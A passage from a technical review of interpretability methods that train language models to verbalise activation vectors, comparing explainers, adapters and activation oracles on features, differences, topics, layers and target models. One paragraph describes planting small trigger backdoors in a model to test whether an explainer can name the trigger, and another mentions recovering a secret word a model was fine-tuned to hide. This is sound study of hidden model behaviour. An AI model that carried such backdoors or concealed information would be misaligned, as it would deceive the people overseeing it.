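Scores can be compared safely only within a column, because the simulator predicts a different quantity for each kind of vector. Every method scores higher on whole activations than on features, but this does not show that whole activations are easier to describe. Whole activations also have no reference labels, so we do not know how high a good description of one would score.

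On whole activations, training adds only about 6 points to the untrained model's score, compared with about 9 on features and 11 on differences. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because SelfIE, the untrained method, had five attempts. Even so, a model with no training in explanation can reach most of the explainer's score on whole activations. This may be because a language model's layers normally process whole activations, whereas an isolated feature or a difference is an unusual input that the model has to learn to read.

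The nearest-neighbour baseline does worse than SelfIE on both new kinds of vector, because the label of a single feature is a poor summary of a mixture. The trained explainer beats the nearest-neighbour baseline by 10.8 points on whole activations and 13.5 on differences, so what it learned from features carries over to these vectors. Explainers built from an unrelated model have much larger drops in score and fall below both baselines.

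### Training on activations instead

Activation oracles have been tested on the opposite transfer, from whole activations to differences. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three kinds of bad advice (medical, financial and about extreme sports), mixed with ordinary chat. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the result to an oracle that had not been trained on difference vectors. Another language model guessed the topic of the fine-tuning from the oracle's answer.

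The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, which means naming the right subject area, such as risky finance. An existing method built for difference vectors scored about the same but needed roughly 100 trial runs to tune. Scores above 2 require noticing that something is wrong with the model. Five of the six fine-tuned models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

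In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write texts that activate a given vector. The reward was higher when one of the target model's activations on the text aligned more closely with the vector, so training needed no labels. The training vectors were activations from English web text and SAE directions, all from one layer of Qwen3.6-27B.

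They tested it on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Each of the 334 vectors was the average activation on 48 texts about a concept minus the average on 48 other texts. A judge saw eight of the model's texts and chose the concept from ten options. The judge was right for 95.8% of the vectors, compared with 92.8% for a natural language autoencoder, 61.4% for passages found by searching 10 million tokens and 19.5% for the untrained model.

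These results look much better than Li and colleagues' results on differences, but choosing from ten options is easier than predicting activity token by token. Averaging over 48 texts also removes most of what is specific to any one text, while a difference between two single sentences still contains it.

The method did worse on vectors that stand for an arbitrary string. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small backdoors into the model, each of which detects a trigger along one direction. When the trigger was a theme word such as "Norway", 35% of the generated texts named it, counting both signs of the direction. The figure was 69% for the better sign alone, but the experimenters had to know the trigger to choose that sign. When the trigger was a three-digit code, no text named it.

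Mixing kinds of training vector does not always help. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding SAE features to their oracles' training data, but left them out of the final mixture because the results were mixed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained on both kinds but do not report a version trained on only one, so their results can't show how much the mixture contributed.

### Between features and topic directions

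Pepper and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer between kinds of vector. Besides the two SAE dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they built topic vectors from 49,637 Wikipedia article titles. For each title, they ran a prompt such as "Tell me about factorials", took the layer 19 activation at the last token and subtracted the average over all topics. The subtraction removes what the prompts share and leaves mostly the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 6 to 20 descriptions of each topic.

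They then tested every adapter on all three sets. The table shows hit rates for features. For topics, it shows how often the right topic is the closest match to the description and how often it is among the closest 100. All figures are percentages and allow six attempts per vector.

| Training vectors | Adapter | Llama Scope features | Goodfire features | Topics, first match | Topics, first 100 |
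|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | scalar affine | 46.1 | 52.1 | 8.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama Scope | with low-rank terms | 44.6 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 13.4 |
| Goodfire | scalar affine | 47.6 | 59.2 | 8.4 | 42.9 |
| Goodfire | with low-rank terms | 43.6 | 55.2 | 2.8 | 19.9 |
| Topics | scalar affine | 39.3 | 47.0 | 79.4 | 97.9 |
| Topics | full-rank | 22.1 | 32.0 | 93.7 | 99.6 |
| None (SelfIE) | none | 30.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 | 17.2 |

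The full-rank adapter is the best on topics and the worst on features, where it falls below the untrained model. The scalar affine adapter scores 14 points lower than the full-rank adapter on topics but 15 to 17 points higher on features. Its 39.3% on Llama Scope is slightly above the 36.6% for the features' own labels, although it was not trained on any SAE features. Low-rank terms also hurt transfer from features to topics. With them, an adapter trained on Llama Scope identifies topics less often than the untrained model does.

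Transfer from features to topics looks much weaker, since no feature-trained adapter puts the right topic first more than 9% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the style of the answers. Given a zero vector, which contains no information, the adapter trained on Llama Scope describes "references to specific locations and their characteristics", while the one trained on topics names the composer of *Eugene Onegin*. A description in the style of a feature label is usually too general to single out one of almost 50,000 articles, but the right topic is still among the closest 100 for 44.6% of the vectors, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

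The topic-trained adapters have the reverse problem, because their descriptions can be too narrow. Texts written to match a narrow description often activate the feature, but the description leaves out much of what else activates it. On detection scoring, where a model uses the description to pick out the excerpts that activate a feature, the topic-trained scalar affine adapter has an F1 of 0.519 on Llama Scope, compared with 0.577 for untrained SelfIE and 0.722 for the original labels. Transfer from topics to features therefore succeeds when measured by whether texts written from the description activate the feature, but not when measured by detection.

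Transfer from topics to SAE features also fails on a second model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Untrained SelfIE has a hit rate of 28.5% on that model's SAE features, and all three topic-trained adapters do worse: 26.1% with low-rank terms, 17.1% for scalar affine and 16.5% for full-rank. Pepper and colleagues write that the Llama pattern replicates on Gemma, but on these features the scalar affine adapter barely beats the full-rank one, and training on topics lowers the hit rate.

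### The dimension of the training vectors

A full-rank adapter memorises its training labels when trained on SAE features, but has the lowest validation loss of any adapter when trained on topic vectors (1.160, compared with 1.366 for the scalar affine adapter). Pepper and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of dimensions the vectors occupy. More than 90% of the variance of the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096.

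Let $P$ be the projection onto those 200 dimensions. The matrix part of the adapter then splits into

$$Wh = WPh + W(I-P)h.$$

For topic vectors the second term is small, so the loss depends mostly on the first, which involves about $4{,}096 \times 200 \approx 820{,}000$ numbers instead of 16.8 million. With 49,637 topics to fit, the adapter has much less capacity to store a lookup table.

The same split probably explains why the full-rank adapter transfers badly. Training on topics hardly constrains what $W$ does to the other 3,900 or so dimensions, where SAE features have large components. By contrast, what a scalar affine adapter learns from 200 dimensions also applies to the rest.

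The number of labels does not explain why training on topics avoided the memorising seen with SAE features, even though topics have about 17 descriptions each and SAE features only one. Adding labels had not stopped the overfitting on SAE features. When Pepper and colleagues trained a full-rank adapter on topics with the article title as the only label, its validation loss still kept falling to the end of training.

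The two sets of vectors also differ, most obviously, in label quality. Claude described known topics, and a filter removed those with inconsistent descriptions, whereas automatic feature labels are often wrong. An explainer can only memorise wrong labels, so they would also widen the gap between training and validation loss. Training on SAE features from a low-dimensional subspace, with their usual labels, would distinguish between the two explanations.

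### Unstated steps in two-hop questions

Topic vectors are still fairly clean, because the topic is in the prompt and the average is subtracted. Pepper and colleagues also applied their adapters to raw activations, using prompts whose answer depends on an entity the prompt doesn't name. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". Here the unnamed entity, called the bridge entity, is Plato. If a description of an activation names Plato, the model may have identified the author as an intermediate step to finding the city.

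The questions come from the TwoHopFact dataset. Pepper and colleagues kept those where the model could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could answer the full question without written reasoning. That left 5,546 questions, 12% of the dataset, and they drew 500 of these. For each question they generated ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, and counted the bridge entity as detected if any description contained one of its names.

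The scalar affine adapter trained on topics detected it in 455 questions (91.0%), and untrained SelfIE detected it in 282 (56.4%). Untrained SelfIE detected it where the adapter did not in only two questions. An adapter trained on Llama Scope features detected it in 66.4% and often named the token at the current position instead of anything more abstract. Many SAE features stand for single tokens, so this answer may well correctly describe part of the activation. When an activation contains many things, the training data influence which of them the explainer reports.

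Pepper and colleagues also compared the topic-trained adapter with linear probes, one for each layer, which map an activation to a text embedding and match it against a fixed list of entities. With ten answers allowed per position, the adapter detected 73.0% of bridge entities at its best layer, and the best probe detected 67.0%. Pooled over all layers and positions, the adapter detected 91.0% and the probes 85.6%. The adapter leads the much simpler probes by 5 to 6 points and, unlike them, doesn't need a list of candidates.

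Pooled detection is a weak criterion because it requires only one correct description out of 6,400. On the 280 questions where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the bridge entity, against 0.38% for SelfIE. Some misses are unavoidable, since at early positions the model has not yet processed enough text to identify the entity. But at the adapter's rate, a user who doesn't already know the answer would see Plato in about 270 descriptions and something else in more than 6,000. Pepper and colleagues do not report how often the bridge entity was the most frequent name.

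With so many attempts, coincidences also count. If a description names the right entity by chance with probability $q$, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-q)^{6400}.$$

A $q$ of only 0.036% gives a detection rate of 90%. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics names people, places and works all the time, so its rate of accidental matches is probably higher than SelfIE's. The single-layer result is harder to explain by accidental matches, because it uses at most 200 descriptions per question and about 0.65% of them would have to match by chance. Counting how often the descriptions name the bridge entity of some other question would have shown whether chance explains the results.

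De Schamphelaere and colleagues included such a control in a similar test on Qwen3.6-27B. They used 92 two-hop prompts and read only the last token at one layer, with eight texts per method. A judge decided whether the texts named the prompt's bridge entity and whether they named another prompt's. The score is the first rate minus the second. The natural language autoencoder scored 70.7 percentage points, their own model 51.1, and Patchscopes, an untrained method like SelfIE, 8.7. Trained explainers can therefore name unstated entities from a single position at rates well above chance.

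Neither experiment establishes that the target model itself had computed the entity. If the activation carried only "author of The Republic", the explainer could still produce "Plato" from facts stored in its own weights. This is more likely in Pepper and colleagues' experiment, because their filter keeps only questions where the model can name the bridge entity, and the same model writes the descriptions. Even if the activation does contain Plato, the model may not have used that information to produce "Athens". Testing this would require replacing the part of the activation that represents Plato with one for another author and checking whether the city changes.

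## How many training examples an explainer needs

An explainer saves work only if it needs far fewer labels than the tool would otherwise have to produce. Its data efficiency is the score it reaches with a given number of labelled examples. Let $S(n; D, T)$ be the score on test set $T$ after training on $n$ examples from source $D$. A scaling curve plots $S$ against $n$ with $D$ and $T$ fixed, so it shows how the score on $T$ changes with more examples from $D$. It doesn't show how a more varied source would affect the score, or how well the explainer handles cases missing from $T$.

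### A thousand features per layer

Li and colleagues trained two explainers, Llama-3.1-8B itself and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, on subsets of their Llama feature labels. They report results for 1,024 features per layer, which they say is 0.8% of the data.

The paper gives two sizes for the full training set. Its main text has 131,000 features per layer, while an appendix has 32,000 per layer or 131,000 in total. The main text must be right, because the dictionary is 32 times as wide as the 4,096-dimensional activation:

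$$32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072, \qquad \frac{1{,}024}{131{,}072} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The appendix's figures are not consistent with each other either, since 32 layers of 32,000 features would total about a million. Llama Scope also includes a dictionary with 32,000 features per layer, which may explain the mix-up.

Across 31 layers, the small training set has 31,744 labels and the full set has about four million, if Neuronpedia has a label for every feature. The abstract's "tens of thousands" of training explanations fits the small set, but the paper's main scores for feature descriptions come from the full set.

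The first three columns of the table below give scores at 1,024 features per layer, with the share of each method's final score in brackets. Li and colleagues publish the shares, and multiplying them by the final scores gives these scores. For example, the Llama explainer's final judged similarity is 76.2, and 71% of that is 54.

| Measure | Llama explainer | Qwen explainer | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour, all data | Untrained SelfIE |
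|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, judged similarity | 54 (71%) | 25 (35%) | 32 (55%) | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Features, simulator score | 36 (80%) | 10 (24%) | 19 (56%) | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| Whole activations, simulator score | 44 (89%) | 10 (46%) | 21 (55%) | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| Differences, simulator score | 26 (81%) | 8 (66%) | 14 (75%) | 18.5 | 21.0 |

The paper lists two shares for held-out features without specifying which of the two measures each belongs to. The table pairs them with the measures on the assumption that they follow the column order of the main results.

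Li and colleagues claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more sample-efficient than nearest neighbours. If so, the Llama explainer trained on 0.8% of the data should do about as well as the nearest-neighbour baseline with all of it. It scores 2 to 7 points higher on three of the four measures and 4 points lower on judged similarity. If the two uncertain shares are swapped, it scores higher on judged similarity (61 against 58.5) and slightly lower on the simulator score for features (32 against 33.7). Either way, the hundredfold figure is roughly right for this baseline.

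Nearest neighbours is a weak baseline for this purpose, though. Untrained SelfIE uses no labels at all, and on all three simulator scores it beats the nearest-neighbour baseline with the full data. A better question is how much of the improvement from training the small set delivers:

$$g(n) = \frac{S(n) - S(0)}{S(N) - S(0)},$$

where $S(0)$ is the untrained model's score and $N$ the size of the full set. On whole activations, the explainer trained on the small set reaches 89% of the final score but only about 15% of the improvement, and its lead of 0.9 points over SelfIE is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. The share is 45% for differences and 39% for judged similarity. On the simulator score for features, the small set brings no improvement at all. These shares are somewhat too low, because SelfIE's score is the best of five attempts. Even so, most of the gain from training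 seems to need more than a thousand labels per layer.

Qwen does worse than the nearest-neighbour baseline on every measure with this many training examples, probably because it must first learn to read another model's vectors. It reaches 66% of its final score on differences only because that final score is low, at 12.3.

The small set also helps test whether the explainer's lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline comes from near-duplicates of the test features, nearly all of which are in the full training set. If Li and colleagues drew the small set at random, any given duplicate had only a 0.8% chance of being included. Even if the same concept had one feature in each of the other 30 layers, the chance that at least one was included would be about 21%. Yet the explainer leads by 22 points of judged similarity with the small set, compared with 17.7 with the full set, so near-duplicates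 are unlikely to be the source of its lead. They may account for part of the rise from 54 to 76, because a larger training set contains more near-copies of the test features as well as more examples to learn from.

### Where the curve flattens

Pepper and colleagues trained scalar affine adapters on varying fractions of the Goodfire features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hit rate on held-out Goodfire features rose steadily at first, then more slowly beyond 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. The hit rate on Llama Scope features, which were not used in training, followed almost the same curve. Pepper and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapter learns something transferable, not just patterns specific to one dataset.

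The flat part of this curve covers only about one doubling, from 20,000 features to the roughly 41,000 available for training out of the 45,418 in the Goodfire set. Li and colleagues' curve spans seven doublings, from 1,024 to 131,072 features per layer. Over that range, their explainer gains an average of about 3 points of judged similarity per doubling, and less than 1 point per doubling on whole activations. The two experiments use different explainers and measures, but gains this small would be hard to see over a single doubling.

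The curve also flattens because the adapter has little capacity. More data of the same kind mainly closes the gap between the losses on training and held-out features, and the scalar affine adapter had almost no such gap on Llama Scope. Extra labels could help the full-rank adapter much more, because it memorised much of its training set. So 20,000 to 30,000 examples is reasonable for an adapter with 4,097 parameters, but may be far too few for a fine-tuned explainer.

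The curve for Llama Scope is flat in $n$, but it covers only one choice of $D$ and two similar choices of $T$, so it also doesn't show that more varied data would be useless. The two choices of $T$, Llama Scope and Goodfire, are both SAE dictionaries with automatic labels, and they come from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Adapters trained on either dictionary seldom identify topic vectors, whereas the scalar affine adapter trained on topics usually does. Changing $D$ therefore has a large effect when $T$ consists of topics, while adding another 20,000 Goodfire features would probably do little to close the gap.

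### More data or more varied data

Activation oracles give the most direct evidence on variety in training data. Karvonen and colleagues started with a training set of 64,000 LatentQA examples, whose questions are about the system prompt, then added 336,000 yes/no classification questions and finally 600,000 examples of predicting nearby text. They tested each mixture on 12 combinations of model and task. The full mixture was best in ten and within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

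These steps increase the amount of data and its variety together. To separate the two, Karvonen and colleagues trained three oracles on Qwen3-8B:

| Training mixture | Question-answer examples | Text-prediction examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA and classification | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| All three sources, cut down | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| All three sources, in full | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

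The cut-down mixture beat the two-source mixture on most measures, even though it had 240,000 fewer question-answer examples and every test used questions. The full mixture did best overall, so more data also helped when the composition stayed the same.

This experiment covers one model and one added task, and it cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of that particular task. An oracle may learn more per example from predicting text from an activation than from answering yes-or-no questions. Training an oracle on 400,000 text-prediction examples alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

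The benefit varies a lot between models. In one test, the target models had been fine-tuned on invented biographies. The oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and had to answer questions about that person, such as what their favourite food was. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model, reached about 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no measurable difference.

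The broader mixture also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma-2-9B. In a task that required identifying the gender a model had been fine-tuned to assume its user was, the oracle trained only on LatentQA data got 91% right at the best learning rate and 65% at the next best. With the full mixture, results changed little except at the highest rate. This matters because someone explaining an unfamiliar model may have no labelled test cases for choosing a learning rate.

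*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compared explainers trained on 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 and 951,000 question-answer pairs, and those trained on larger sets gave better answers. The paper attributes the improvement to data that is both larger and more diverse, so these results don't separate the effect of size from that of diversity either.

In another of its experiments, an explainer trained on classification and on summarising the gist of a text, but not on factual questions, scored 0.143 on factual questions. The scores are BERTScores, which compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. When the training data also included factual questions, the score rose to 0.361, while the score on the original tasks stayed at 0.314. Joint training may also have involved more examples in total, but the content of the new examples is a much more plausible explanation than their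 number, because the score rose so much on factual questions and not at all on the other tasks.

The order of training mattered too. Training on factual questions after the original tasks gave almost the same factual score, 0.366, but the score on the original tasks fell to 0.195. Widening an explainer's range therefore requires mixing the old training data with the new.

Some useful training data needs no labels. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first trains its adapter to reconstruct the input text from an activation, using 469,000 examples. This step improved the answers with both 500,000 and 951,000 question-answer pairs, and helped more with the larger set. Unlabelled text therefore seems to add to what the explainer learns from question-answer pairs, even when there are many of them.

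### The cost of the labels that remain

If an explainer needs labels for $n$ of a dictionary's $N$ features, those labels cost $n/N$ as much as labelling the whole dictionary, and training and running the explainer adds to that. With 30,000 labels, that fraction is 66% for the Goodfire dictionary but 23% for a dictionary with 131,072 features.

Whether labelling fewer features saves money depends on the price of a label. At Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million features, labelling all 131,072 features costs about $26 and labelling 30,000 costs $6. Pepper and colleagues took 4 to 6 hours on one A100 chip to train an adapter for a model of this size. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, training adds $8 to $12, about half of the $20 saved. Choosing the best of several descriptions for each feature adds further cost. Across all of Pepper and colleagues' experiments, generation scoring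 took about 72 GPU-hours, about as much as all the training (50 to 80).

The saving is larger when the labels have to meet a quality standard. Karvonen and colleagues had descriptions written for 20,000 SAE features at each of three layers and kept those with a detection score above 80%. This left about 45,000 descriptions and cost roughly $1,000, or 2.2 cents per description kept. They give this cost as one reason they did not take the approach further. At that price, labels would cost about $2,900 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and about $670 for a training set of 30,000.

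These calculations hold only if a small training set is enough. Li and colleagues' best explainer was trained on labels for nearly every feature in its dictionary, so almost none were left for it to label. Collecting that many labels is worthwhile only if the explainer is used on vectors from outside the dictionary, such as whole activations and differences between activations.

For such vectors, money may be better spent on a different kind of training data than on more feature labels. Pepper and colleagues paid about $300 for some 840,000 descriptions of 50,000 Wikipedia topics, or 0.6 cents per topic. They gave the labeller each topic, so they did not have to train an SAE or search a corpus for passages that activate a feature.

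## New layers

An explainer is trained on vectors from particular layers of the target model, but a user may want to explain vectors from a layer that has no SAE and no labels. Published results about layers support three claims that are easy to confuse: that an explainer doesn't need to be told which layer a vector comes from, that a single explainer can serve many layers, all of them in its training data, and that an explainer can work on a layer missing from that data. Only the third claim is about generalisation to an unseen layer.

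### Explaining a vector without its layer number

Li and colleagues' prompts for SAE features include the layer number. To test whether the explainer relies on this number, they removed it from 100 test prompts or replaced it with a wrong one. They compared the first ten tokens of each new description with those of the original. 77.3% of the tokens matched when the number was removed, and 75.2% matched when it was wrong.

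Li and colleagues call these figures conservative because a paraphrase counts as a mismatch. But feature labels often open with a stock phrase such as "references to", so descriptions of two unrelated features may share some of their first ten tokens. Measuring the match rate between descriptions of unrelated features would have shown how much these stock phrases raise the figures.

An explainer that doesn't need the layer number may treat all layers alike, or it may recognise the layer from the vector. In activation patching, it can recognise the layer. Li and colleagues retrained their patching explainers without the layer in the prompt, and the share of exactly correct predictions did not fall. It was 65.0% without the layer and 64.0% with it for Qwen3-8B, and 49.7% without and 48.6% with it for Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained Llama to name the token and the block of layers that an activation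 came from, given only the activation and the input text. It got both right in 98.7% of test cases.

An explainer that can identify the layer could have learned separate rules for each layer, and those rules might not help on a layer it has never seen. The 98.7% figure applies to whole activations, averaged over a block of layers. The layer may be harder to identify from a single SAE feature, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

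### Features that recur across layers

Li and colleagues suggest that the explainer doesn't need the layer number because SAEs at different layers find roughly similar directions. This is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction present at one layer remains at later layers unless a layer in between cancels it. For example, if layer 10 adds a direction for Portugal, the separately trained SAEs for layers 11, 12 and 13 can each find it, and the labeller will probably describe it similarly each time.

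The nearest-neighbour baseline offers a check. It can search the training features of all layers or only those of the test feature's own layer, $S_{\mathrm{train},\ell}$. Because the larger set contains the smaller one, searching all layers always finds a neighbour at least as similar:

$$\max_{v_i \in S_{\mathrm{train}}} \langle v_i, v\rangle \;\ge\; \max_{v_i \in S_{\mathrm{train},\ell}} \langle v_i, v\rangle.$$

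That neighbour's label is better only if similar directions mean similar things at different layers. If not, features from other layers are distractors and the score should fall.

Li and colleagues write that searching all layers works better on Llama-3.1-8B, though they report only the all-layer score, 58.5. The improvement more likely comes from features that recur across layers, since chance similarity is unlikely to explain it. Searching 31 layers instead of one raises the number of candidates from 131,072 to about four million, but if they all pointed in random directions, the expected cosine similarity with the nearest one would rise only from about 0.07 to 0.08.

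On Gemma-2-9B, searching all layers scores 32.4 and searching only the same layer scores 33.1, with standard errors of 0.8. Including features from other layers therefore doesn't help or noticeably hurt. The scores could also be close because the nearest neighbour usually came from the same layer anyway, but Li and colleagues do not report how often it did.

Features that recur across layers would make a left-out layer easier to explain, because the explainer would have trained on near-duplicates of many of its features from neighbouring layers. A random split within one dictionary also allows this kind of leakage.

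### One adapter for many layers

Pepper and colleagues compared a single adapter for all layers with a separate adapter for each layer. They used scalar affine adapters and the Llama Scope dictionaries with 32,000 features per layer. They trained the single adapter on features from all 32 layers, without giving it the layer number. They trained each of the other 32 adapters on one layer and tested it only on that layer.

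| Training data | Trainable numbers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (SelfIE) | 0 | 41.0% |
| Each layer separately | 32 × 4,097 | 64.7% |
| All 32 layers together | 4,097 | 65.7% |

The test used little compute and counted a success at any of four scales, so these rates are too high to compare with the hit rates from the paper's other experiments, though the comparison within the table is fair. The pooled adapter's one-point lead is statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but it may come from having up to 32 times as much training data. The more important result is that one adapter can replace 32 without lowering the success rate.

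Pepper and colleagues were surprised by this and took it to mean that directions in the residual stream keep their meanings from layer to layer. They also suggest that the bias vector, which accounts for most of the adapter's improvement in loss, may instead act as a general prompt that makes the frozen model write feature descriptions, whatever the layer.

The comparison can only test whether layers need different scales and biases, because a scalar affine adapter cannot rotate a vector. If layer 25 used a different direction for Portugal than the frozen model uses at its input, an adapter trained on layer 25 could not correct for it any better than the pooled adapter. The two adapters tied, which shows that one scale and one bias are enough for all layers, as the general-prompt explanation predicts.

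But a general prompt cannot explain the whole hit rate, because on its own it would produce the same kind of description for every feature. The frozen model must also be able to interpret vectors from many layers when they are inserted at its embedding layer, or it could not write specific descriptions that activate the right features. The model itself has this ability, and untrained SelfIE already shows some of it.

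Pepper and colleagues trained a full-rank adapter, which can rotate vectors, for each of four Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used topic vectors from the middle half of each model's layers, such as layers 7 to 20 of 28, again without giving the adapter layer numbers. Every adapter far outperformed untrained SelfIE on average over the same layers. They write that this definitively confirms cross-layer generalisation, but they did not test any adapter on a layer outside its training set.

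A single full-rank matrix may also contain separate rules for separate layers. In Llama, topic vectors from one layer lie mostly within about 200 dimensions. If the same holds for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its 24 middle layers need at most

$$24 \times 200 = 4{,}800$$

dimensions, fewer than the 5,120 its activations have. One matrix could then translate each layer's topic vectors in a different way. Neighbouring layers probably overlap too much for it to do so completely, but good scores on the training layers can't rule it out.

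The Qwen adapters also worked better on some layers than others. The adapter for the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the right topic first for 32.3% of topics at its best layer, compared with 39.9% for the 14-billion model. Both models have activations of the same length, so their adapters are the same size, but the larger model's adapter has to cover 32 layers instead of 24. Pepper and colleagues mention the equal adapter size as a possible cause of the lower score. They also note that the 32-billion model's best layer is 38% of the way through the network, compared with 63 to 73% for the other three models.

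### Layers missing from the training data

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth, then tested them on other layers. Performance on yes/no classification questions remained strong at depths of 33% and 66% but was substantially worse at 0% and 10%. They give the scores only in a chart.

Both depths that worked lie between trained ones. In a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B, the trained depths are layers 9, 18 and 27, and the two untrained depths that worked are layers 12 and 24, each three layers from the nearest trained layer. A depth of 10% is about layer 4, only five layers below the lowest trained one. These results support interpolation between trained layers, while those from the early layers suggest that extrapolation is harder. Karvonen and colleagues discuss no layer beyond 75%, so it is unclear how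 well explainers work in the last quarter of the network.

They give two possible reasons for the failure at early layers. These layers may contain less of the information that the questions ask about, and their activations may look unfamiliar to the oracle. To separate the reasons, one would also need an oracle trained on the early layer. Let $S(A \to \ell)$ be the score at layer $\ell$ of an explainer trained on the set of layers $A$. The cost of leaving the layer out is

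$$\Delta_\ell = S(A \cup \{\ell\} \to \ell) - S(A \to \ell).$$

If $\Delta_\ell$ is near zero, training on the layer would not have helped, and a low score there probably means that the information is missing. If $\Delta_\ell$ is large, the information is present but the explainer fails to read it. Karvonen and colleagues report only the second term, so they can't say how much each of these two causes contributes to low scores.

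*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that the residual stream at the very first layer has very small cosine similarity with what comes before it, while similarity from layer to layer stays fairly stable afterwards. This would make the first layer unfamiliar, which might explain the failure at 0% depth. It less easily explains the failure at 10%, which is already past the sharp change.

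Classification is also one of the easier tasks for an oracle. On harder tests, such as recovering a secret word that a model was fine-tuned to hide, Karvonen and colleagues compared only layers from the training data, and 50% depth gave better results than 75%. Bauer and colleagues also found that results depended on the layer, using their own tests, which score oracles relative to chance. Layer 22 of 36 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, and feeding the oracle layers 21 to 25 together improved the score further. These differences are another reason to compare a left-out layer with the same layer after training on it, rather than with another layer.

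For explainers trained on SAE features, neither Li and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues report a test on a left-out layer. Such a test would have been easy to run, because each of the 32 single-layer adapters could be tested on the other 31 layers without further training, giving 992 combinations of training and test layer. The results would show how quickly performance falls with distance from the training layer, and whether an adapter works better on later layers than on earlier ones. A smaller test is possible with layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, for which Li and colleagues had no training features, but they do not publish their explainer's score on whole activations from that layer.

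The two-hop experiment by Pepper and colleagues provides some indirect evidence of generalisation to new layers. Their topic adapter was trained only on layer 19, yet it named the unstated bridge entity at more layers and token positions than untrained SelfIE did. So the adapter is useful beyond its training layer. But the test changed the kind of vector as well as the layer, and the pooled detection rate does not show how much layer 19 contributed.

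Some designs cannot be applied directly to an unseen layer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a separate adapter for each layer, and Li and colleagues use a separate matrix for each layer to convert vectors for an explainer of a different size. For an untrained layer, the user would have to train a new adapter or matrix, or reuse one from a nearby layer.

### Vectors from outside the residual stream

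Each layer also contains vectors outside the residual stream, such as those inside its attention block and MLP. In early experiments, Li and colleagues tried to explain features from other components of the target model, but their explainers reproduced the descriptions poorly. They mention this in a footnote that gives no scores and doesn't name the components.

They hypothesise that a vector has to enter the explainer at the same type of location it came from. They insert vectors at the embedding layer, which is part of the residual stream, so a vector from any layer of the stream arrives in a similar space. A vector from inside an MLP does not, because its individual numbers have no counterparts in the stream and, in Llama-3.1-8B, there are 14,336 of them instead of 4,096.

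Experiments on where to insert residual-stream vectors give this idea some support. For an oracle on Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues got results 1 to 11% lower when they inserted activations after the first layer instead of the second. On two smaller models, the choice did not significantly affect training loss. Bauer and colleagues report that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the embedding did significantly worse than runs that added the activation after the second layer. They suspect that the residual stream is in the right basis only after the first layer, but they ran no formal comparison, and the two methods also scale the vector differently.

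The hypothesis could be tested on MLP vectors. The MLP's output matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ converts a vector $v$ from inside the block into $W_{\mathrm{out}}v$, the vector it adds to the residual stream. If an explainer can describe $W_{\mathrm{out}}v$ but not $v$, it probably fails on $v$ because $v$ is outside the residual stream. If it can describe neither, the features may be harder to describe or have worse labels.

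## Explaining a different model

An explainer that works for only one model has to be retrained for each new model a lab releases. The amount of retraining depends on how the explainer and the new target are related. A researcher can build an explainer from one model but train it on another model's vectors and labels. She can also take an explainer trained for one target and use it on a second, either without changes or after training only a new adapter. Or she can use it on a fine-tuned version of its original target, which might suit a lab that keeps updating the same model.

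### Building the explainer from another model

Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

They trained several explainers on the same SAE features of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. One explainer was a copy of the target. Another was Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training but lacks the later training on longer and multilingual texts. The others were the instruction-tuned version of the target, the larger Llama-3.1-70B and the unrelated Qwen3-8B. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two columns are simulator scores.

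| Explainer | Held-out features, judged similarity | Held-out features, simulator score | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
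| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

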